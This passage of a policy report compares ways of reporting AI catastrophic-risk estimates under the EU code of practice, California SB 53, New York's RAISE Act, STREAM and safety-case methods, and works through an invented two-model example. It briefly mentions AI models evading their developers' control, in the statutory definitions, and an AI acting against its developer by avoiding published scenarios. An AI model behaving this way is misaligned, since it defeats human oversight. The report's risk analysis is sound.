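The code requires estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve. If the AI Office came to regard explicit risk models like SaferAI's as the state of the art, it could argue that a single-word estimate was no longer enough. A developer could answer that the code lists a single word as an acceptable format. The text of the code does not settle the dispute.

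### Safety margins and stated uncertainties

Signatories define tiers of risk, mainly by what an AI model can do, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. In that decision they must include a safety margin for several kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the assessment, testers may not have drawn out everything it can do, similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

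The code does not set the size of the margin. Suppose a developer's next tier begins where an AI model lets an extra 10% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task, and the developer's trial finds an extra 5%. The developer adds 2 percentage points for sampling error and 4 for better prompts that users might discover. The total is 11%, so it treats the model as having reached the tier. A competitor with the same trial result could add 1 point for each and stay below the tier at 7%. Signatories must give the AI Office details of their margins, so the office could at least ask the competitor to justify its smaller additions.

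Signatories must also forecast when they will have an AI model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. The measure on estimating harm has no such requirement, so a developer can describe the risk from a dangerous capability as "moderate" without giving a range.

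Before releasing an AI model, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. It includes the results of their risk modelling, their risk estimates with a justification, and an explanation of uncertainties about how people will use the model. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

One of the most useful requirements is that signatories list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, that is grounds for updating the report. A developer whose "low" rating depended on its AI model's limited capabilities, as METR thought Anthropic's did, would have to say so and name the capability that would invalidate the rating. But the public may never see this, because signatories only have to publish a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce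 systemic risk.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the rules leave providers much discretion, and that biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that when providers make judgement calls, such as when to stop testing or what counts as a conclusive result, they don't have to disclose them as decisions. This is only partly true of signatories, who must record the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and give that record to the AI Office on request. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would still help outside readers because they cannot request the record.

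### California and New York

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is usually called SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier AI model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the AI model doing at least one of these things:

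- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the 2025 text, including its separate term "critical harm". The new text defines catastrophic risk as California does, as shown in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The two states' laws also require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE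 Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

Neither law attaches a probability to "foreseeable" or "material". One developer might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance material while another uses a threshold of 1 in 50, and both could report that they found no catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier, narrower version of the New York bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, but that phrase has no number attached either.

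When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases a frontier AI model, California law requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer doesn't have to give a probability, a range or a level of confidence. The state legislature declared that standardized, objective reporting was necessary, but the law sets no format for it. These developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, before frontier AI existed.

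A developer that wanted to state a probability for the legal definition could not simply copy a published one. SaferAI estimated total yearly damage from many cyberattacks, whereas the laws count only harm from a single incident. Thousands of ransomware attacks could cost billions of dollars a year without any one reaching $1 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic question used a much higher threshold for deaths than the laws do and included epidemics in which AI played no part. Both laws also exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, so an estimate requires a baseline without the AI model, like the internet-only group in the Active Site trial.

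Both laws forbid a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Lawyers might therefore prefer "low" to "0.1%", because a vague word is harder to prove false. But the exception should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong, particularly if the developer published its range and assumptions.

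These state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, two members of Congress circulated a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The bill used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and added independent audits every six months. Meanwhile, Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

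### STREAM

Reports on dangerous-capability evaluations often omit basic details. For its o3 report, for example, OpenAI used a public biology benchmark but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. That made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can only interpret the score if they know exactly what changed.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for such reports after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though much of it would apply to other tests. The main criteria are:

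| Part of the report | What it should disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance to the threat | The capability of concern, a sample question, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" that capability |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, how graders scored them, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the AI model, which safeguards were active, and how testers drew out its abilities |
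| Performance | Average or maximum scores, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how their test differed, or why there was no human baseline and what replaced it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would prove it false, predictions of near-term performance, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

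In an invented example, a developer writes, "The model scored 62% on a virology test, above expert level." Under STREAM, the same result would look more like this: "With safeguards off, the model scored 62% on 120 short-answer questions (95% interval 53–71%, five runs). Twelve virologists averaged 41% with internet access and two hours. Before testing, we said a score below 40% would rule out expert-level troubleshooting. Two of our six reviewers think the questions are too easy to support any conclusion about laboratory work."

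The second version is longer, but it lets readers ask whether twelve virologists are enough and whether the two reviewers are right. Stating the 40% cut-off in advance also makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome score. If some details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public version and showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. They also recommend printing that body's statement in the report.

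Outsiders can also use the criteria to score a report. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a stylised graded report, so their example does not show how real developers would score. A high score would not prove that a model is safe, because STREAM covers only how well developers report a test, not the quality of the test itself. A developer could meet every criterion without estimating the probability of harm.

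### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Its main claim is usually a plain statement, such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer could state its confidence in such a claim.

Barrett and colleagues explain confidence with a weather forecast. If a forecaster's past predictions of sunshine were wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in a new prediction of sunshine. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, not the weather itself. A claim about AI can also contain its own probability, for example "the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1% a year". They note that developers face a trade-off, because a weaker claim is easier to support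 with high confidence.

The two figures do not combine into an overall risk unless the developer also estimates what happens if the argument is wrong. If a developer is 90% confident in the 1% claim, and the yearly chance of such damage would be 10% if the claim were false, the overall chance is at most

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.019

Almost all of the increase from 1% to 1.9% comes from the possibility that the argument fails.

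To calculate confidence in the main claim, analysts give each supporting claim its own probability. Some of these claims follow from a test record, while others require a forecast. An invented safety case for an AI model that seems too weak to carry out a certain cyberattack might rest on three claims:

- The AI model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts in the test setting. It failed all of 300 independent attempts, which supports this claim with about 95% confidence.
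- The testers tried as hard as a capable attacker would. The developer judges this 90% likely.
- No new tool or technique will make the AI model much better at the attack during the next year. This is a forecast, and the developer gives it 80%.

If the claims are independent and the argument needs all three, the confidence is their product:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.68

The "sum of doubts" method instead adds the doubts about each claim, here 5%, 10% and 20%, and subtracts the total from 100%, which leaves 65%. This is a lower bound on the confidence however the claims are related. The confidence also cannot exceed 80%, the probability of the weakest claim, so assuming independence matters fairly little in this case.

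The example also shows where more work would help. Another 700 failed attempts would remove nearly all doubt about the first claim but raise overall confidence only from 68% to 72%, whereas halving the doubt about the forecast would raise it to 77%. A developer that kept running the same test would strengthen the most objective part of its case but leave most of the doubt unresolved.

Barrett and colleagues propose making the forecasts through a Delphi study in which AI models replace all the human experts. They argue that others could reproduce the results and inspect the reasoning more easily than with human experts. But the AI models may share mistakes, as with SaferAI's simulated experts.

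A bigger difficulty is that small doubts accumulate quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a cyber safety case and found that each component needed 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95%. With 70 independent components, each would need about 99.93% for the same overall confidence. They doubt that anyone can be so sure of a claim about the future, and leave open whether practical methods can reach the confidence needed for catastrophic risks.

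Separate arguments for the same claim could help, provided they don't share a weakness, as Anthropic's four did. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that outside critics search for flaws. The search may improve the safety case even if the final percentage is unreliable.

### Room for several risk models

These rules and proposals neither require nor forbid developers to show several risk models. The EU code permits it most clearly, because signatories must report the results of their risk modelling and can choose any adequate format. The code might come to require several models if regulators accepted the practice as the state of the art. But signatories must ultimately decide whether the risk is acceptable. If one model put the risk below the acceptable level and another put it above, they would have to justify relying on the first or choose a margin large enough to cover the second.

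SB 53 and the RAISE Act also permit several risk models, but they may discourage developers from publishing the pessimistic ones, because a published estimate of a 2% risk is evidence that the developer foresaw it. But a developer that had two serious risk models and summarised only the reassuring one would find it harder to argue that its statement was reasonable. Because the laws are new, it isn't yet clear which concern will influence companies more.

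STREAM comes closest to requiring several interpretations, through its criterion on notable disagreements. That criterion applies to what a test result means, not to the whole path from capability to harm. A safety case with a single confidence figure, by contrast, merges the disagreements into one number. The developer could avoid this by repeating the calculation for each view. If a second analyst gave the forecast in the invented safety case 40% instead of 80%, the overall confidence would be 34% instead of 68%. Reporting both calculations would show that the analysts agree about the test record and disagree only about the coming year.

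## One risk estimate reported in three ways

Estimates in different fields mix measurement and judgement in different proportions, and few of them set out rival risk models of the same harm.

| Case | Mostly measured | Mostly judged | Risk models shown | Decision it served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor safety | Failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts | Human error, shared causes of failure, how a containment behaves during a melt | One in 1975, with conflicts averaged; pooled expert models in 1990 | Comparing designs and ranking accidents |
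| Sea level | Past warming, sea level and ice loss | Whether ice sheets will collapse | Two ranges, built from four distributions without weights | Planning coastal defences |
| Colorado River | Past flows | Which futures to simulate, what counts as failure | Four accounts of future flow, run through one simulation | Choosing ways to save or add water |
| AI time horizons | Success on timed tasks | Choice of tasks, some human times, shape of the curve | None, since a horizon is a capability, not a risk | None directly |
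| Biological risk | Novices' success in a laboratory | Number of attackers, chance of an epidemic | One explicit risk model, alongside surveys | Choosing safeguards for AI models |
| Cyber risk | Test scores, some data on past attacks | Effect of AI on each factor | Nine, each for a different kind of attack | Ranking defences |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Tests of its AI models | Ratings such as "low" | One | Releasing AI models |
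| Extinction forecasts | Almost nothing | The whole probability | Two informal ones, behind the two groups' answers | Government policy, though critics object |
| EU code of practice | Test results | Risk level and safety margin | As many as the developer chooses | Accepting a risk before release |

Sea-level scientists and Colorado River planners came closest to showing rival risk models side by side. SaferAI's nine cyber risk models could all be right at once, so they are not rivals. The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about the same event, but neither group wrote its assumptions down as a calculation. A small invented example shows what changes when a developer writes its assumptions down this way.

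### Twelve tests out of forty

A developer gives an AI model 40 tests of skills that an attacker would need, and the model passes 12, or 30%. The 95% interval for sampling error runs from about 18% to 45%. The developer's staff judge that, without the model, the chance of a certain kind of catastrophic attack is 1% a year. The developer has promised to delay the release if that chance is above 2% a year with the model available.

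Its analysts disagree about what holds attackers back. Some think that many people would attack if they knew how. On this view, which is risk model A, an AI model that supplies the missing skill raises the risk steeply:

risk under A = 1% × (1 + 10 × pass rate) = 1% × (1 + 10 × 0.30) = 4.0%

Others think that hardly anyone wants to attack, so extra skill makes little difference. This is risk model B:

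risk under B = 1% × (1 + pass rate) = 1% × (1 + 0.30) = 1.3%

Across the interval for the pass rate, A's risk estimate ranges from 2.8% to 5.5% and B's from about 1.2% to 1.5%. A's whole range is above the threshold and B's is below it, so sampling error cannot change the decision under either risk model. If the developer ran 400 tests and the AI model again passed 30%, A's range would narrow to about 3.6% to 4.5%, and the analysts would still disagree.

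Under A, the risk exceeds 2% if the AI model passes more than 4 of the 40 tests. Under B, the risk reaches only 2% even if the AI model passes all 40, so no test result could have delayed the release.

### As a single number

An analyst who believes B could report the result in two sentences:

> We put the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack at 1.3% (95% interval 1.2% to 1.5%). This is below our threshold of 2%.

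An analyst who believes A could write, just as honestly, that the risk is 4.0% (2.8% to 5.5%) and above the threshold. The two intervals don't overlap, although both come from the same 40 tests. B's interval is narrow only because the pass rate has little effect on the estimate under B, but readers will probably take it as a sign that the developer knows the risk well.

The statement is quick to read and its conclusion is clear. But readers can't recover the pass rate, the baseline or the assumption about attackers. Kutej and Rass criticise single probabilities for showing neither the possible range nor the assumptions. The interval here gives a range but omits the disagreement that matters. Readers also can't tell that 1 percentage point of the 1.3% would exist without the AI model. The AI model adds 0.3 points under B and 3 points under A, a tenfold difference, while the totals differ only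 threefold.

### As an average

A developer that doesn't want to choose between A and B could give them equal weights:

> We estimate the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack at 2.65% (95% interval 1.2% to 5.3%). This is the equally weighted average of two risk models and exceeds our 2% threshold.

Readers now know that the authors were undecided, and they can use 2.65% directly in a cost-benefit calculation. They cannot recover the separate estimates of 4.0% and 1.3%. The wide interval suggests a large disagreement between the risk models, but it could be just as wide if both models gave 2.65% and the tests were very imprecise.

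Many readers would also wrongly assume that the risk is most likely to be near the middle of the interval, 2.65%. That value is in the gap between the two risk models, and only about 2.5% of the averaged distribution lies between 1.5% and 2.8%. Wilson and colleagues consider a plot of the full distribution more informative than an interval, and here a plot would show two separate peaks.

Whether the average exceeds the threshold depends on *w*, the weight on A:

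4.0*w* + 1.3(1 − *w*) = 2, so *w* = 0.7/2.7 ≈ 0.26

Anyone who gives A a weight above about 26% should therefore put the risk above 2%. The developer's choice of equal weights, which no data supported, determined the decision. Sampling error does matter to someone who averages, because it changes the break-even weight. That weight would be about 51% if the true pass rate were 18%, and 14% if it were 45%.

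### As two risk models

The third version is longer. It keeps A and B apart and marks what each figure rests on.

| Part of the estimate | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests passed | 12 of 40, or 30% (95% interval 18% to 45%) | Measured |
| Choice of tests and pass mark | Set by the developer's staff | Judged |
| Yearly risk without the AI model | 1% | Judged, from sparse records |
| Risk if attackers lack skill (A) | 4.0% (2.8% to 5.5%) | Judged formula, measured pass rate |
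| Risk if attackers lack motive (B) | 1.3% (1.2% to 1.5%) | Judged formula, measured pass rate |
| Risk threshold | 2% | Company policy, set before the tests |

> A and B cannot both be right, and we cannot tell from our tests which one is. The risk is above our threshold if A gets more than about 26% weight. Our five assessors gave A weights of 10%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 60%. The ranges cover sampling error only. The results apply to attackers who use this version of the AI model with ordinary tools, and we do not know how far they apply beyond that.

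The last sentence follows *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which recommends attaching a blunt statement of limits to every result.

Readers of this version can compute the average for any weight they choose, or replace a formula they find implausible. The report should include the assessors' weights because readers could not recover the authors' own opinion from A and B alone. Three of the five put the risk above the threshold. A company that released the AI model anyway would have to explain why it sided with the other two.

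Readers can also test the judged baseline. Both risk models would put the risk under the threshold if the baseline were below 0.5%, and over it if the baseline were above about 1.5%, so the choice between A and B affects the result only between those values. Real estimates may have no single choice that matters this much. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that all four factors in SaferAI's cyber risk models contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk, so settling one of them would still leave a wide spread.

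### Arguments for and against averaging

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* came out of a workshop with 22 experts, who increasingly agreed that the field will need several risk models, partly because they inform different decisions. To find out whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, analysts need a risk model that is clear near the threshold. To choose safeguards, they need one that represents how each safeguard would interrupt an attack.

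The other reason is deep uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* treats agreement between risk models with different assumptions as grounds for more confidence. When the models disagree, analysts learn which assumptions matter most. The paper also supports averaging the models' results and cites Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its past predictive skill. In weather forecasting, this method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower intervals than the unweighted forecasts.

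Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, but the analysts in the invented example would have to set the weights by judgement, because evidence would build up too slowly. Suppose they start with equal weights and a year passes without an attack. The chance of this was 96% under A and 98.7% under B, so A's weight falls only from 50% to 49.3%. It would take about 38 such years to bring it down to 26%, and the AI model would be obsolete long before then.

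Equal weights are not a neutral substitute, because they depend on how people count risk models. If the developer's staff wrote three slightly different versions of B and one of A, the equal-weight average would be

(4.0 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.3)/4 ≈ 1.98%

The release could then go ahead, although nobody had learned anything about attackers.

Averaging would work well across a hundred unrelated disputes like this one. If each side were right half the time, the errors from using 2.65% in every case would largely cancel out. But the dispute over skill and motive is the same for every AI model a company releases, so if A is right, the company will underestimate the risk each time.

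It is sometimes unnecessary to weight the competing risk models, because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, two models can disagree about the size of a risk and still rank the possible responses in the same order. Suppose the developer can either add a filter that halves the AI model's effective pass rate or pay for supplier checks that cut every attacker's chance of success by two thirds.

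| Measure | Risk under A | Risk under B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Filter | 2.5% | 1.15% |
| Supplier checks | 1.3% | 0.4% |

Using the supplier checks is the better choice under both risk models. With the checks in place, even the top of A's range is about 1.8%, so the release meets the threshold whichever model is right.

Such agreement is less reassuring when the risk models share inputs, as A and B share the 1% baseline, and even less so when both estimates come from the same source. For example, Murray and colleagues gave their simulated experts two similar cyber tests, and the resulting estimates of uplift were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the simulated experts were consistent, but their estimates could still be wrong.

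The workshop paper's list of open research problems includes how to combine the results of several risk models and how to explain the differences between those results to policymakers.

### Separating scenario writers from underwriters

In the invented example, the same staff wrote the risk models and weighed them. *Dark Speculation* proposes splitting a similar job between two groups. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the people and AI models involved, the place and the order of events. Insurance underwriters, who had no part in writing it, then estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The agency publishes the story with an updated risk estimate, then starts another.

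The proposal builds on a US terrorism insurance exercise. In one round, insurers had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium across several neighbourhoods. They didn't have to estimate the probability of the bombing, which is the harder task, as it is for AI catastrophes.

*Dark Speculation* also gives a formula for what analysts miss if they skip the exercise. Suppose a kind of event happens *λ* times a year on average and costs *ξ* each time, and the analysts would have taken it into account anyway with probability *π*. On average, their estimate of yearly losses is too low by

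(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*

For a hypothetical event that happens once in 200 years, costs $40 billion and has a 25% chance of being considered by the analysts, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.005 × $40 billion, or $150 million a year. It assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they overestimated the frequency tenfold, the new estimate would be much further from the truth than the old one.

Separating the writers from the underwriters should make that error less likely. Writers who have spent weeks on a frightening story may come to believe it, while underwriters can read it sceptically and give it a very low frequency. But if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process could lead to a needless ban, and without a real catastrophe there is no evidence to correct their estimates. Publishing the stories is also risky, because an AI model acting against its developer could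 avoid the scenarios people had prepared for.

A developer could divide the work on risk models in the same way. One team would write A and B, and an outside team would supply the weights. An author could still add an eccentric risk model but could not decide how much it counted. This fits the view of some workshop participants that developers should produce the basic risk models and independent evaluators should challenge or extend them.

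### Whether a rational agent has one probability

People who think of probability as degree of belief may find two answers evasive. *What's this probability you're reporting?*, a forum post, objects to people reporting a probability "according to my model" that differs from what they believe overall. An overall degree of belief has a definite meaning, and theories of betting and decision explain how to use it. The average of several models lacks a definite meaning until its author explains which models it includes, why it includes that many, and how to weight them.

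This is a strong objection to an unexplained average, but a much weaker one to separate risk models. A commenter on the post suggests reading such a figure as a conditional probability. A's 4.0% is then the chance of a catastrophe if A is correct, which is perfectly well defined. Each reader can still arrive at one probability:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(A) × 4.0% + *P*(B) × 1.3%

The developer, its insurer and its regulator may each have a different *P*(A). If the developer reports only the total based on its own *P*(A), the other two cannot recalculate the total with theirs. A report for many readers therefore needs to give more than one probability, even if every rational person has exactly one.

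In the doctoral thesis *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Bradley argues that rationality does not always require a single probability. When evidence is poor, Bradley prefers to represent belief with a set of probability functions, and expects rationality only to rule out some options. Suppose an analyst can say only that A's weight is between 10% and 60%. The risk is then between about 1.6% and 2.9%, so the analyst can reasonably defend either releasing the AI model or delaying it. But it would be irrational to reject a nearly free safeguard that lowers the risk under both A and B.

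Bradley accepts that this leaves some decisions very hard, but a company with a release date still has to decide. The forum post concedes that using several models can be reasonable under deep uncertainty, as in robust decision making, as long as people explain that they are doing so and why.

### Convenient readings and wide ranges

A manager who wants to release the AI model will be drawn to B, and a campaigner who wants to stop it will be drawn to A. Some evidence supports this worry. Two studies in *Seeing What You Want to See* found that people's motives and worldviews affected how they imagined the probabilities within a vague numerical range. Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability did not explain the effect, but it was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) also found that people given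 a range differ widely in the distribution they imagine.

These experiments tested ranges rather than pairs of risk models, but they suggest that publishing the invented result as a bare "1.2% to 5.5%" would be a mistake, because readers could imagine whatever they liked in between. If the report names the assumption behind each figure, a colleague can at least ask the manager why attackers would lack motive. Publishing a single number doesn't prevent a convenient choice either, because the author can make that choice before anyone else sees it.

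Authors may also use wide ranges to protect their reputations. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) asked people to judge forecasts in hindsight. Participants tended to blame forecasters less, and find them more credible, when the forecast gave a range instead of a point. This should encourage honest authors to publish ranges, but it also rewards authors who make them too wide.

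Separate risk models are easier to challenge than a range, because people can check what each one predicts. For an AI model that passes 60% of the tests, A implies a risk of 7% and B implies 1.6%. If A is right, many people are also trying to carry out attacks and failing for lack of skill, so police records should contain many bungled attempts, whereas B implies few attempts of any kind. A few years of such records might be better evidence for choosing between A and B than decades without a catastrophe.

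A developer need not include every conceivable risk model. Lewis and colleagues refused to treat the assumption that control rods fail independently as a serious bound, and a developer could likewise leave out any risk model that all its assessors consider less than, say, 5% likely to be right. It should list the models it leaves out so that others can object.

### One trigger for regulators

A regulator must allow a release or block it, and companies want to know the rule beforehand. At present, companies largely set their own rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that some developers stop a release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others require stronger safeguards. Outsiders therefore struggle to compare developers' decisions. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But established risk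 standards don't require a single value for each risk, according to the same paper.

A single trigger can work with several estimates if the regulator decides in advance how to treat them. In the invented example, it could choose among these rules:

- **Block if any accepted risk model exceeds 2%.** A exceeds it, so the AI model stays unreleased. This is cautious, but it gives the most pessimistic risk model a veto.
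- **Block if the average exceeds 2%, using the regulator's weights.** With 20% on A, the average is 1.84% and the release goes ahead.
- **Block if the AI model passes more than 10% of the tests.** This gives the same result as A, in terms of something that outsiders can check. The regulator would need more than 40 tests, though, since 4 passes out of 40 has a 95% interval of about 4% to 23%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that setting or enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, whereas rougher estimates or lower bounds may be enough for ranking safeguards. That advice favours the rule that lets any accepted risk model block a release, which is in tension with the paper's support for averaging. At 20% weight on A, an average permits a release that an upper bound would block. The regulator's choice between them depends on how it weighs the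 harm of a needless delay against the harm of a catastrophe, which a risk model cannot determine.

### No part is purely objective

Even the row marked "measured" involves judgement, because someone chose the 40 tests. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analysing AI benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different notions of performance and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. For example, the interval of 18% to 45% would be too narrow if the 40 tests came in related groups.

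The labels are still useful because readers can use them to see what can be checked. Another laboratory could rerun the tests and regrade the answers. If its graders disagreed about three answers in either direction, the AI model would have 9 to 15 passes, and the risk under A would be between 3.25% and 4.75%. No laboratory could check the factor of 10 in A's formula this way. A reader who treated the pass rate and that factor as equally subjective would have no reason to prefer a report with 40 tests to one with none.

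A developer could misuse the labels by marking a doubtful figure as measured. Published guidance offers some protection. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, asks evaluators to document their methods and report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also recommends recording every modelling choice. In the invented example, an outsider could use such a record to find out who chose the factor of 10, on what evidence, and whether they had considered 3 or 30. With a factor of 3, A would give 1.9%, and the analysts would no longer disagree about the release.
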